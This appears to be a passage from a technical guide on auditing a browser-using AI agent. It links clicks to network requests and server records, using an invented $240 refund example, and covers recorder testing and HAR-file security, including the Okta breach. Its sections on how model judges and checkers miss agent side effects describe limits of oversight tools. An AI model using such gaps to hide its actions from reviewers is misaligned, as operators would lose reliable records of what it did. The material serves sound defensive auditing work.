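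Twenty graduate students each browsed for 30 minutes, producing an average of 2,357 requests and 61 user actions that generated traffic. The rules, together with a list of trusted sites, accounted for 99.6% of the requests. Only 1.9% followed directly from a user action, while 87.4% were triggered by other requests. The program recorded only GET requests, so the study doesn't show how well the rules would handle a refund sent by POST.

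Zhang, Yao and Ramakrishnan, in *Detection of Stealthy Malware Activities with Traffic Causality* (2014), replaced the fixed rules with a model that learns triggering relations. A triggering relation exists when one event is among the direct or indirect causes of a later one. Their method has four steps:

1. Pair each request with earlier requests that might have triggered it. A filter based on the requests' sites removed 94.7% of the possible pairs in the main browsing data.
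2. Describe each pair by about ten features, such as the time between the requests, whether the same program sent both, and how similar their addresses, hosts and referrers are.
3. Train a classifier on labeled pairs to decide whether the first request triggered the second.
4. Join the positive pairs into a graph and follow it backward from each request until it reaches a user input, called the root.

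The researchers call a request with no root a "vagabond" and treat it as suspicious. In this reference, a vagabond commit request would be assigned to "none".

The evaluation used more than 6 GB of traffic, but about 96% of that was packets from a single server. The data that best resembles an agent's session is 230 MB from 20 people who each browsed for half an hour, with 45,988 requests and 899 user events. On this data, a Bayesian network, one of three classifiers tested, correctly judged whether events were linked for 99.75% of pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, so a classifier that found no links would also score well. The network found 99.6% of the real links, and its precision was 0.956, so about 1 in 23 of the links it reported was wrong. It assigned the correct root to 99.94% of events.

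The labels came partly from simple rules like those used in 2012, with manual checking, so the accuracy partly measures how well the classifier reproduced those rules. If the rules and the reviewers both missed a delayed request, the accuracy would not reflect the error.

About 1.2% of the requests had no root. Zhang and colleagues describe 169 of these as suspicious, including requests to trackers and sites that host malware. Another 157 were automatic software updates, and 244 lacked information such as a referrer because of how the servers were set up. Roughly seven in ten requests without a root were harmless. An operator should expect similar results and treat "none" as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

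One of their tests shows a weakness of time windows. They wrote a program that sent data out immediately after a user's action, to hide it among the legitimate requests. A method based only on timing would have linked that traffic to the user, but theirs found no valid trigger for it. A malicious browser extension on an agent's machine could do the same to make its requests look like the agent's.

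An operator probably doesn't need to train such a model for one billing portal. Browsers now often shorten the referrer to the site's name, which weakens a feature the method relied on. However, CDP's initiator is better evidence than the features the researchers had. The graph is still useful because it can represent indirect causes, such as a click that loads a page whose script then sends the commit request. Deemon, a security testing tool covered in the next section, extends such a graph to the server.

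An operator can test whether a click caused a request by changing when the click happens. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method in the 2016 Android study. Few app requests had a meaningful referrer, so they inferred which requests triggered others from how delays spread between them. In a test account, the harness opens the refund page several times and clicks "Approve" after 5, 9 and 14 seconds. If the request always follows the click by the same interval, it depends on the click. If it starts at the same time in every run, regardless of when the click happens, something else sends it. A final run without a click checks whether the request still occurs. This is stronger evidence than any pattern in a single recording because the operator changed the suspected cause and observed the result.

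### Finding clicks without an action log

Sometimes the operator has a proxy log but no record of the agent's actions, as may happen with a consumer product. Researchers who study browsing habits have tried to identify clicks from such logs alone. For *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), Vassio, Drago and colleagues collected three months of traffic from ten volunteers and used their browser histories to label more than 12,000 page visits among 600,000 requests. About 2% of the requests resulted directly from a user's action, close to the 1.9% in the 2012 study.

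They trained classifiers on 17 features of each request:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| Earlier rules written by hand | 0.711 | 0.870 |

Precision is the share of reported user actions that were real, and recall is the share of real actions that the method found. The decision tree was wrong about roughly one in ten of the actions it reported, and it missed roughly one in ten real actions. That is accurate enough to study the habits of thousands of households, but not to decide whether an agent approved a particular refund.

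The method would probably do worse on commit requests, because Vassio and colleagues were looking for visits to web pages. Their most informative feature was the number of later requests that listed a given address as their referrer. A page visit leads to many such requests, but a refund sent in the background with a 204 response leads to none, so the refund would look like automatic traffic. The study also covered only unencrypted traffic up to 2016, and web pages have changed since then. A log of the agent's actions, even with imprecise times, is much better evidence than clicks inferred from traffic.

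### An algorithm for linking

The following code combines the signals. For each commit request it returns an action, a confidence grade and the reasons:

```python
GRADES = ["weak", "probable", "strong"]

def grade(why):
    if "identifier" in why or ("call stack" in why and len(why) > 1):
        return 2
    if "isolated" in why or len(why) > 1:
        return 1
    return 0

def link(req, actions, usual_delay):
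    found = []
    for a in actions:
        delay = req.time - a.time
        if delay < 0:
            continue                      # a cause can't come later
        why = []
        if req.carried_id == a.id:        # carried by the page's own code
            why.append("identifier")
        if a.handler in req.stack:        # function this button calls
            why.append("call stack")
        if a.rare_values & req.values:    # unusual text typed in the form
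            why.append("typed value")
        if a.isolated and req.time <= a.quiet_until:
            why.append("isolated")
        if delay <= usual_delay:
            why.append("timing")
        if why:
            found.append((grade(why), a, why))

    if not found:
        return None, "none", ["no recorded action fits"]

    best = max(g for g, _, _ in found)
    ties = [(a, why) for g, a, why in found if g == best]
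    action, why = max(ties, key=lambda t: t[0].time)
    if len(ties) > 1:
        return action, "weak", why + ["another action fits equally well"]
    return action, GRADES[best], why
```

`req.carried_id` is an identifier the page passed from the click to the request. A number the harness adds to all traffic doesn't qualify, because it indicates only when the request started. `a.handler` is the function the button called in a test account, and `a.rare_values` holds unusual values the agent typed into the same form before the action. `a.isolated` is true if the harness waited for the network to become idle before and after the action. `usual_delay` is the time window measured for this kind of request.

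If several actions fit equally well, the code chooses the most recent one and lowers the grade to "weak". Zhang and colleagues also favored the most recent chain of requests when chains had tied scores, based on their knowledge of Android traffic. For a payment, the reviewer should look at all the candidate actions.

Applied to versions of the refund case, with a window of 55 milliseconds, the code gives these results:

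| Case | Reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The request starts 14 ms after the click, with `approveRefund` in its stack | Call stack, timing | That click, strong |
| The portal queues the approval for up to three seconds, and the harness waits for four seconds of quiet | Isolated | That click, probable |
| A script clicks "Approve" twice, 20 ms apart, and one request follows the second click | Call stack and timing for both | The second click, weak |
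| A person clicks "Approve" an hour after the agent did | Call stack | The agent's click, weak |
| A timer sends an approval, and the agent never clicked "Approve" | None | None |

In the fourth case, the code links a person's approval to the agent because the person's click isn't in the action log. Reviewers should therefore use a weak link only to decide where to look, and the report should not count it as the agent's action. If people share the browser with the agent, a script in the page can record every click, including theirs. Any click the script records without a matching command from the harness probably came from a person.

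The code doesn't subtract anything for contrary evidence, such as a request from a different frame or a false `hasUserGesture` flag, because either can occur after a real click. It is better to store these values with the result so the reviewer can see them.

The grades are ordered categories, not probabilities. To measure their reliability on a particular site, the operator can run the code on sessions from a test account where the cause of each request is known, then count the errors in each grade. If a "strong" link is wrong, the cause is usually a function that the page calls from both the button and a timer. The operator can fix this by removing that function from the list of handlers or by also requiring an isolated action.

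When the code returns "none", the operator should check for a gap in the action log before attributing the request to the page. The trace may have started late, or the agent may have acted through a script that the harness didn't log. If the log is complete and the test account shows no timer that sends such a request, the refund is an unexplained effect, and someone should find out who else was using the browser.

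## Linking server records to the request, with a worked example

Linking a commit request to a click covers only what happened in the browser. To show that the click produced a particular refund, the operator must also match the request with the service's records, such as a webhook, an email or an audit log entry. Each match needs a join key, a value that appears in both records and shows that they concern the same event.

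The grades from the previous section also apply to joins. A join is strong if both records contain an identifier unique to one event. It is probable if ordinary values such as the amount and the customer match and only one record fits, and weak if several records fit.

### Object numbers

If the portal's response to the approval contains the refund number R-7731, any later record with that number concerns the same refund. The recorder should save every identifier in the response, because the operator may not know which ones will appear elsewhere.

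Some identifiers are too general to link a record to a single request. A customer number appears in every record about that customer, and Stripe's `payment_intent` is the same for every refund of one payment.

Each company also numbers its own objects. The refund might be R-7731 in the portal and `re_1234` in Stripe, so the operator needs a record that contains both. The portal's developers can create one by storing R-7731 in the refund's metadata, which is a set of labels that Stripe keeps with the object. Stripe can often also supply a reference number that the customer's bank can look up, though for a card refund it can take up to seven business days to arrive.

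### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key links repeated copies of one request. IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft standard, also lets the server recognize a copy by a fingerprint computed from the request's content. An investigator should compare the request bodies too, because two requests with the same key but different amounts are not copies.

According to Stripe's *The Event object*, each webhook event can include the ID and idempotency key of the API request that caused it. In the refund case, that is the request from the portal's server to Stripe, not the one from the browser to the portal. The operator can use the key only if the portal logs it or builds it from a known value such as R-7731. A null request ID means the event was automatic. If a bank later rejected the refund, the resulting event would probably be automatic, so the operator should match it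 by the refund's own number.

Unlike version 1 of Stripe's API, PayPal answers a repeated request with the payment's latest status, so two copies of one request can have different responses. If the client leaves out PayPal's request identifier, PayPal treats the repeat as a new request. Chargebee, a billing service, recognizes a repeat for only 30 minutes. The operator therefore needs to know how much time passed between the copies as well as whether their keys match.

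### Trace identifiers

An operator who also runs the portal can follow one identifier through all the portal's servers. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) requires a tracing tool that receives a `traceparent` header to send the header with its outgoing requests. The tool changes the header's 16-digit identifier for each step but normally keeps the 32-digit one. If the developers include the longer identifier in every log entry, one search will find the approval, the database write and the call to the mail service.

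Many companies save only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in 100, because saving all of them is expensive. The header has a flag for requesting that later servers record the trace, but they can ignore it. The company should therefore save every trace from the agent's account. Anyone can send a made-up identifier, so an identifier from outside the company doesn't prove where a request came from.

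A server may also start a new trace when a request arrives from a system it doesn't trust. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes links that connect the new trace to the old one. These links help inside the company that runs the server, but a payment company is unlikely to share its traces with a customer.

### Amount, recipient and time

Without a shared identifier, the operator has to match records by ordinary values such as amount and time. Suppose the portal issues two other $240 refunds at random times during an eight-hour day. By the formula in the previous section, the chance that at least one falls within a given ten-minute window is 1 − exp(−2 × 10/480), or 4%. If a bank statement gives only the date, the window is the whole day and the chance rises to 86%.

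Adding the customer's name removes most accidental matches. It doesn't help with a retry, or with a colleague who answers the same complaint, because those refunds have the same customer and amount.

The amount can also differ between records. Stripe's *Where is my customer's refund?* explains that a partial refund made soon after the charge may reduce the charge on the customer's statement. If a customer paid $960 and received $240 back this way, the statement would show a single charge of $720, so searching it for $240 would find nothing.

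### Correcting for clock differences

To join records by time, the operator has to estimate how far the server's clock differs from the browser's. The `Date` header in each response gives the server's time in whole seconds. Let *D* be that time, *s* the browser's time when it sent the request, and *e* its time when the response arrived. The server wrote the header at some moment between *s* and *e*, when its own clock was between *D* and *D* + 1. If the server's clock is ahead by *θ* seconds, then:

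*D* − *e* < *θ* < *D* + 1 − *s*

One response gives a wide range, but several together can narrow it:

| Request sent | Response arrived | `Date` header | Range for *θ*, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.412 | 14:03:07.597 | 14:03:07 | −0.597 to 0.588 |
| 14:04:20.910 | 14:04:20.980 | 14:04:21 | 0.020 to 1.090 |
| 14:05:02.700 | 14:05:02.760 | 14:05:02 | −0.760 to 0.300 |

Only offsets between 0.020 and 0.300 seconds fit all three, so the portal's clock is ahead of the browser's. An audit log entry stamped 14:03:07 therefore corresponds to a time between 14:03:06.700 and 14:03:07.980 on the browser's clock.

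Cached responses can have an old `Date` header, so the operator should leave them out. If the ranges don't overlap, a clock may have changed during the session, or several servers with different clocks may have answered. The computer that writes the audit log may also have a different clock from the computer that answers the browser.

If the browser never contacts the payment company, the harness can send the company its own read-only query and apply the same calculation to the response.

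### One request with several effects, and several requests with one

A single approval can create a refund, a payment instruction and an email. The record should therefore have one row per effect and a separate list of links between requests and effects. This structure also covers bulk actions. In Stripe's dashboard, for example, a user can select several payments and refund them together. The operator can tell how many refunds to look for from the number of payments selected.

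One effect can also produce several messages. Stripe may send `refund.created` and `charge.refunded` for the same refund, and then `refund.updated` when the bank's reference number arrives. The operator should group these by the refund's identifier and count them as one effect.

A service sometimes combines the results of several requests. Ignoring fees, a company might receive a single bank deposit of $4,120 from $4,360 in sales minus the $240 refund. Stripe's *Payout reconciliation* explains how to list the transactions in an automatic payout. In the *Payout reconciliation report type*, the `trace_id` field holds the bank's reference for the deposit, and `source_id` identifies the object behind each transaction, such as the refund. This `trace_id` is unrelated to Trace Context. Stripe doesn't offer this transaction-level reporting for manual payouts, so a company that uses them has to work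 out which transactions each payout includes.

A company can also record merged work in its own systems. If a nightly job processes 50 approvals together, OpenTelemetry lets the job's trace entry link to all 50 requests, whereas naming only one as its parent would leave out the other 49.

### Deemon's chain from click to database

*Deemon* (Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues, 2017) recorded the full chain from a user action to the database. It did this to detect cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request to another. To find requests an attacker could exploit, it first had to identify those that changed stored data.

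Their tool worked as follows:

1. A tester recorded a task, such as changing a password. The tool replayed the actions in Firefox.
2. A proxy held the resulting requests and forwarded them to the server one at a time.
3. After the page loaded, the tool waited four seconds for requests from scripts, then accepted no more and began the next action. The tester could change this delay.
4. The tool linked the first request in the queue to the action.
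5. After each response, it collected a list of the functions that had run on the server and extracted the database queries from it.

The tool stored all this as a graph linking actions to requests and requests to queries. It also traced values along these links, for example from a password typed in the browser to the query that saved it.

It replayed each task twice to see which values changed. An operator can use the same comparison in a test account to look for join keys. A number that differs between two otherwise identical refunds may identify the individual refund, while one that stays the same is too general to do so.

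#### What the researchers had to control

Pellegrino and colleagues ran each application in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state they could save and restore. They turned on Xdebug, which records the functions a PHP program calls, in the server's settings and opened remote access to collect its files. The tool supported only PHP applications with MySQL databases.

Even with this much control, they had to drop 10 of the 20 applications they started with. Four used Java or Python, three ran into a bug in Xdebug, two required payment, and one needed a public email server.

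#### Results on ten applications

The remaining ten included online shops, forums, and accounting and email software. The tool classified 1,186 of 1,380 requests, or 86%, as changing the application's state. Many of these only updated a login session or logged a visit. The researchers therefore discarded database queries that occurred more than once in a recording, treating queries that differed only in their values as the same. This left 164 requests. In AbanteCart, an online shop program, the number fell from 335 to 8.

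A manual check of the discarded queries found only session management, logging, activity tracking and caching. This supports using the filter on the paper's recordings, but the filter would be a poor choice for an agent's log. If an agent approved two refunds in one session, both approvals would use the same kind of query, and the filter would discard them.

The researchers then ran 219 tests to see whether an attacker could trigger the changes. In 29 of them, the server made the expected change, and 17 of those were exploitable. According to the paper's abstract, they found 14 previously unknown vulnerabilities across four applications. These attacks matter for an agent's record because a forged request can produce a genuine refund without a click on "Approve". The browser recording may still contain the request, with another site in its `Origin` header.

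If the page sends an analytics request just before the refund request, the waiting rule wrongly links the click to the analytics request. The rule also misses requests that start after the wait ends.

Only the server's operator can reproduce this chain, because doing so requires changing the server's settings and reading its function calls and queries. The portal's owner would probably do this on a test copy, since forwarding requests one at a time would delay other users. Trace identifiers are more practical on the live site.

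### The $240 refund from click to bank statement

In this version of the example, the portal queues the refund and replies with status 202 instead of 204. The customer, Example Ltd, had paid $960 by card several weeks earlier. The company that runs the agent has its own Stripe account and receives copies of customer emails. The customer later supplies a bank statement.

All the times and identifiers are invented:

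| Record | Time (UTC) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Action 37 | 5 October, 14:03:07.398 | The agent clicks "Approve" |
| Request A | 14:03:07.404 | POST to an analytics company |
| Request B | 14:03:07.412 | POST to `/refunds/approve` for $240; response 202 with refund number R-7731 |
| Request C | 14:03:07.640 | GET `/refunds/R-7731`; response "queued" |
| Request D | 14:03:08.150 | POST that checks for new messages every five seconds |
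| Audit log | 14:03:07, portal's clock | R-7731 approved from the shared billing account |
| Webhook | Created 14:03:09, received 14:03:10.214 | `refund.created` for `re_1234`, $240, with R-7731 in the metadata |
| Customer email | 14:03:12 | "We have sent your refund of $240. Reference: R-7731" |
| Bank statement | 14 October | Credit of $240 from the company |

Only request B commits anything. Request A goes to a known tracker, and request D was already repeating before the click. Request C contains the refund number but only reads the refund's status, so a matching number alone doesn't identify the commit request.

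The operator can now connect the records:

| Join | Key | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action 37 to request B | `approveRefund` in the call stack, and a gap of 14 milliseconds | Strong |
| Request B to the audit log | R-7731 in the response and the log entry | Strong |
| Audit log to the webhook | R-7731 in the refund's metadata | Strong |
| Audit log to the email | R-7731 in the message | Strong |
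| Webhook to the bank statement | Amount, company and approximate date | Probable |

Together these records support all four claims about the refund. The 202 response shows that the portal accepted the request, and the audit log shows that the portal stored the approval. The bank statement shows that $240 reached the customer, but its link to this refund is weaker than those of the other records. That link becomes strong if Stripe supplies a bank reference and the customer's bank confirms it.

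Without R-7731 in the metadata, the operator would have to match the webhook by amount, original payment and time. That would give a probable match here because only one refund fits, but it would fail in the next version of the example.

### A duplicate refund and a colleague's refund

Suppose the page still shows no change and the agent clicks "Approve" again at 14:03:49.210. The browser sends another POST 14 milliseconds later, and the portal replies with a new number, R-7732. The portal generates a new idempotency key for each click, so Stripe creates a second refund, `re_1235`.

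The separate refund numbers show that the second click caused a second refund. If the browser had automatically resent the first request, the proxy log would show two POSTs after one click. If the portal had recognized the second request as a duplicate, it would have returned R-7731 both times, and the record would link both requests to one refund.

The operator can't tell from the numbers whether the agent was supposed to issue two refunds. The user's instruction was to issue one refund, so the operator labels R-7732 a duplicate.

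At 14:06:40, the portal's audit log lists a third $240 refund to Example Ltd, R-7733, from the same shared account. Stripe's webhook identifies it as `re_1236`. The customer, amount and account match those of the agent's refunds, which were made only a few minutes earlier. But no response in the agent's recordings contains R-7733, and neither the proxy log nor the browser recording has a POST that could have created it. The operator records it as an unexplained effect. The next day, a colleague confirms approving the refund from another computer, and the IP address in the portal's log matches that computer.

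The missing match alone would not have proved this, because a record may be late or incomplete. In a 2017 discussion about Stripe's webhooks, a contributor, Remi, suggested waiting a few minutes for a match and then assuming that someone had made the change in the dashboard, but called the idea "hacky". Leach (2017) later announced in *idempotency key with webhooks* that events would include the idempotency key.

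Newer Stripe events can include details of the client that made the request (*Class Event.Reason.Request*), and these can identify the API key (*Class Event.Reason.Request.Client.ApiKey*). That would help if the colleague had used a different program with its own key. But here all three refunds went through the portal's server, so they would have the same key.

By 15 October, the customer's statement lists three credits of $240. Each credit could belong to any of the three refunds, so the individual links fall from probable to weak. The statement is still good evidence that all three refunds arrived, since the number of credits and their $720 total match the refunds the company issued.

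### The finished record

The final record has one entry for each refund. The operator can keep the original files separately and refer to them by identifier:

```json
{
  "run": "billing-2026-10-05",
  "portal_clock_ahead_seconds": [0.020, 0.300],
  "customer": "Example Ltd",
  "amount_each": "240.00 USD",
  "effects": [
    {
      "refund": "R-7731",
      "label": "expected",
      "action": {"id": 37, "confidence": "strong"},
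      "request": {"id": "B", "status": 202},
      "joins": [
        {"record": "audit log", "key": "R-7731", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "webhook re_1234", "key": "R-7731", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "email", "key": "R-7731", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "bank credit", "key": "amount, company, date",
         "confidence": "weak"}
      ]
    },
    {
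      "refund": "R-7732",
      "label": "duplicate of R-7731",
      "action": {"id": 38, "confidence": "strong"},
      "request": {"id": "E", "status": 202},
      "joins": [
        {"record": "audit log", "key": "R-7732", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "webhook re_1235", "key": "R-7732", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "bank credit", "key": "amount, company, date",
         "confidence": "weak"}
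      ]
    },
    {
      "refund": "R-7733",
      "label": "unexplained",
      "action": null,
      "request": null,
      "joins": [
        {"record": "webhook re_1236", "key": "R-7733", "confidence": "strong"},
        {"record": "bank credit", "key": "amount, company, date",
         "confidence": "weak"}
      ],
      "later_explanation": "Colleague confirmed approval on 6 October"
    }
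  ],
  "bank_total": {"refunds": 3, "credits": 3, "amount": "720.00 USD"}
}
```

Each join has its own confidence grade because a single grade for the whole refund would hide the weak link to the bank statement. The third refund stays labeled "unexplained" even after the colleague's confirmation, which goes in a separate field so that a later reader can tell what the recordings showed from what the operator learned by asking.

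## Testing the record for gaps and protecting it

The finished record in the refund example lists three refunds, and the bank statement supports that number. Operators often have no such total to check against. If a recorder misses a whole kind of request, the record still looks complete, so the operator has to test the recorder with effects whose number and causes they already know. The files also need protection because they may contain enough information to operate the account and because someone could alter them later.

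### One known request by each route

The first test checks capture alone. The operator puts a page on a server they control, and the page sends one marked request by each of the routes in the earlier coverage table. The server logs every request that arrives. Part of the page's script might look like this:

```javascript
const run = crypto.randomUUID();
const probe = route => `/probe?run=${run}&route=${route}`;

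button.addEventListener("click", () => {
  fetch(probe("fetch"), {method: "POST", body: "marker-1"});
  socket.send(JSON.stringify({run, route: "websocket"}));
  frame.contentWindow.postMessage({run, route: "frame"}, FRAME_SITE);
  window.open(probe("new-tab"));
});

addEventListener("pagehide", () =>
  navigator.sendBeacon(probe("beacon"), "marker-2"));
```

`socket` is an open WebSocket. `frame` is a frame from a second site, and the frame's script sends a request when it receives the message. The `pagehide` event occurs as the user leaves the page.

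The harness should click the button through the same setup it uses for real work and close the browser in the same order. The operator then searches each recording for the run's identifier and compares the results with the server's log. A request that reached the server but appears in no recording is a gap. If a request is missing from the server's log too, either the test page is faulty or the setup blocks that route. The setup should block the service worker route if the operator has turned service workers off.

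The search should include request bodies, since a recorder that lists the POST but drops "marker-1" would also lose the amount of a refund. The page should also send the hard-to-record requests from earlier sections: a POST that ends in a redirect, a request whose response breaks the CORS rules, and a request whose body is too long for the browser's event. The test takes seconds, so the operator can repeat it after every update to the browser, Playwright or the proxy.

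### Planted effects and three measures

The operator also needs to test whether its rules recognize a commit request and whether the links are right, which the page doesn't do. This requires a test account on the real service and a list of planted effects, which are changes that the tester makes on purpose and writes down. Whoever runs the linking code shouldn't see the list until the record is finished.

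Some planted effects should come from the agent's clicks. Others should come from a colleague's browser, a scheduled job or a timer in the page, because a good record does not link those to any of the agent's actions. The tester should also include a few decoys that change nothing, such as previewing a price or clicking an inactive button.

Three measures summarize the result:

- The capture share is the number of planted effects in the record divided by the number planted.
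- The linked share is the number of effects linked to the right action divided by the number that the agent's actions caused.
- The wrong-link share is the number of wrong links divided by all the links in the record.

Suppose a tester plants 200 effects, 160 through the agent's clicks and 40 by other means:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture share | 192 of 200 effects are in the record | 96% |
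| Linked share | 148 of the agent's 160 effects have the right link | 92.5% |
| Wrong-link share | 7 of 155 links are wrong | 4.5% |

Three of the seven wrong links point to the wrong click, and the other four attribute a colleague's refund to the agent. The operator needs both the linked share and the wrong-link share because code that always picks the nearest click would raise both. Links graded "weak" should stay out of both counts. The operator should count separately any decoys that the record lists as real effects.

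The operator should also calculate the capture share separately for each route and type of effect. A recorder could capture 96% of effects overall by catching every refund but missing every email.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no misses doesn't prove that the recorder never misses. If the recorder misses each effect with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

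(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*.

| Trials without a miss | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no further misses. Even a 1% miss rate may be too high, because if an agent issues 500 refunds a month, the record would omit five of them on average.

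Making the trials independent is the hard part. If the tester clicks the same button 300 times in one session, a setting that happens to be right for that session will be right for every click, so the tester learns little more than from a single trial. The tester should spread the trials over separate sessions, days, sites and types of effect. Even then, 300 trials divided equally among five routes give a bound of 1% for that mixture but a weaker bound of 4.9% for each route. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of effect that the tester didn't think to plant.

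Between full tests, the harness can send one harmless marked request at the start of every real run and another at the end. If either is missing from the recording, the recorder started late or stopped early.

### Judging side effects from screenshots

Planting effects takes work, so an operator might prefer to have a person or a language model look for side effects in the agent's ordinary log. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and answered several questions about each run, including whether the agent took unnecessary actions "that could lead to unintended side effects". Model judges answered the same question from the agent's actions and reasoning and the page's final screenshot or accessibility tree.

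The next table compares some of the judges with the experts on the 1,106 runs set aside for testing. Precision and recall are calculated by taking the experts' answers as correct.

| Judge | Final view of the page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accessibility tree | 14.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Accessibility tree | 9.0% | 55.6% |
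| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | Accessibility tree | 6.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% |

The recall figures imply that the experts flagged 72 of the 1,106 runs, or 6.5%. A judge that flagged every run would have 6.5% precision and 100% recall. GPT-4o came close to that, since its figures imply that it flagged about 860 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more selective but missed more than half of the runs the experts flagged. The final screenshot didn't help GPT-4o mini, which had 76.4% recall and 7.2% precision without any view of the page.

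These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experts' answers are also an uncertain standard. In 89.3% of the cases checked, a second annotator agreed with the first about whether the agent succeeded, but this figure does not cover side effects.

The benchmark doesn't measure network capture, because neither the experts nor the judges could see the traffic. The question also concerned actions that *could* cause harm, so an expert could flag a run in which nothing changed and pass one in which a necessary click sent an unwanted email. The results do show that these models' reading of an ordinary log was a poor substitute for a record of effects. In one run, the agent put a box of cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase. A recording of the traffic would have shown no commit request for an order.

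### Testing the checker with damaged records

The program that checks the record can also fail. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested their checking program by damaging copies of their records. EnvOS is a test environment in which data changes while an agent works. For example, a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has read its location. EnvOS archives the stored data, the server's access log, what the model received and what the agent did. Separate code then uses the archive to check whether the run was valid and whether the agent succeeded.

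In two of the tests, other companies' models designed the damage. In one, a GPT-6 chat wrote cases from excerpts of the rules, and the researchers built them. In the other, the external test, a Gemini agent designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them.

| Test | Damaged records caught | Counted as clean | Neither | Valid records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 designs | 24 of 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
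| External set | 25 of 39 | 12 | 2 | 3 of 16 |

Simple log checks caught only 4 of the 39 damaged records in the external set, partly because of what they covered. In a separate comparison, limited to the 12 kinds of damage to clinic records that the simple checks were meant to find, the simple checks and the full system each caught 11. On the insurance workflow, the full system caught 10 of 12 and the simple checks caught 6. Kadu and colleagues built that comparison after seeing how their system worked, and they dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in the external set. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often the system would miss damage elsewhere.

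The results also don't show how many requests a HAR file or proxy misses. EnvOS takes its evidence from applications that the researchers run, including the stored data, which an operator on someone else's site doesn't have. Its failures are still relevant, because it missed a duplicate submission that appeared only in the access log, and a second $240 refund could be missed in the same way. It also failed to detect that the end of a recording was cut off.

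An operator can run a similar test on the billing record. Someone who didn't write the checking code makes copies of a good recording and damages each one in a different way:

- delete the refund POST but leave the click
- duplicate the POST and give the copy a new refund number
- change $240 to $2,400 in the request but not in the response
- move the server's times by an hour
- cut off the last minute

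The checker should flag each of these and accept the untouched copies. The operator should count "no verdict" results separately because they are neither catches nor misses. After correcting the checker or a site rule, the operator should rerun older recordings. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in EnvOS during development, and seven had already affected code that had scored a model's run.

### Why HAR files are dangerous to keep

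A full HAR file includes the agent's session cookie. Anyone who copies the cookie into another browser may be able to act as the user until the session ends, without a password or a second login step. They could approve refunds, and the portal's audit log would list the approvals under the agent's account.

These files can contain secrets besides cookies. The guide *HTTP Archive Files*, from the makers of the open-source login system Authelia, warns that an export can include the username and password from the login form, a token in a web address, and the data sent for the second login step. A password usually stays valid much longer than a session. The bodies may also contain customers' names, messages and bank details.

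#### The Okta breach

In 2023, an attacker used HAR files in this way against customers of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), the company's first notice, says that customers had uploaded files with their support cases. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the attacker had access to files from 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers, between 28 September and 17 October. Some of the files were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attacker used to take over the sessions of five customers.

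The attacker got in through a service account, which is meant for software. An employee had saved its password in a personal Google account, and Bradbury thinks the password most likely leaked because someone compromised that Google account or the employee's personal device.

Okta's investigation also shows how a log search can miss an event. When a user opened a file from a support case, the system logged one type of event. The attacker opened files from a separate tab, which logged a different type of event with a different identifier. Okta searched the logs linked to support cases and missed the downloads for 14 days, until a customer, BeyondTrust, gave it an IP address to search for. Okta revoked the tokens in the files on 17 October. A day later, it discovered that its copy of the log lacked the final hours of the attacker's access, and it found more stolen HAR files using the complete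 log.

Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) later added that the attacker had downloaded a report containing names and email addresses. Okta's renewed review included re-creating the attacker's reports by hand. An outside forensics firm found no evidence of further malicious activity, according to Okta's closing notice.

### What browser exports remove

Chrome's default export leaves out three headers that carry cookies and login credentials. Posit's *Capturing a HAR file* (2026) reports that all Chromium-based browsers above version 130 do this. It also explains how to include the headers, because Posit's support staff often need them. The default therefore gives little protection in a case like Okta's, where customers make the file for a support team.

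Google's *Network features reference* gives only those three headers as examples of what the default export omits. An operator should assume that passwords in request bodies, tokens in web addresses and secrets in less common headers remain in the file.

The default also applies only to exports from the Developer Tools, not to Playwright's HAR files, proxy logs or raw CDP events. Traces can contain screenshots of private data. The operator can log in to a test account with a distinctive password, record a short session, and search every resulting file for the password and the cookie.

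The safest step is to invalidate the secrets in the record. When a run ends, the harness should log the agent out and try the old cookie on a page that only displays data. If the page still opens, the server hasn't ended the session, and an administrator should revoke it. ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta’s data breach* quotes Okta's advice to remove all credentials, cookies and session tokens from a HAR file before sharing it.

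### Redaction that keeps the joins

If the operator replaces every sensitive value with "REDACTED", a reader can no longer match the refund request to the audit log, because the value that links them is gone too. Replacing each value with a hash instead can preserve the match. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code that is always the same for the same data and is impractical to reverse.

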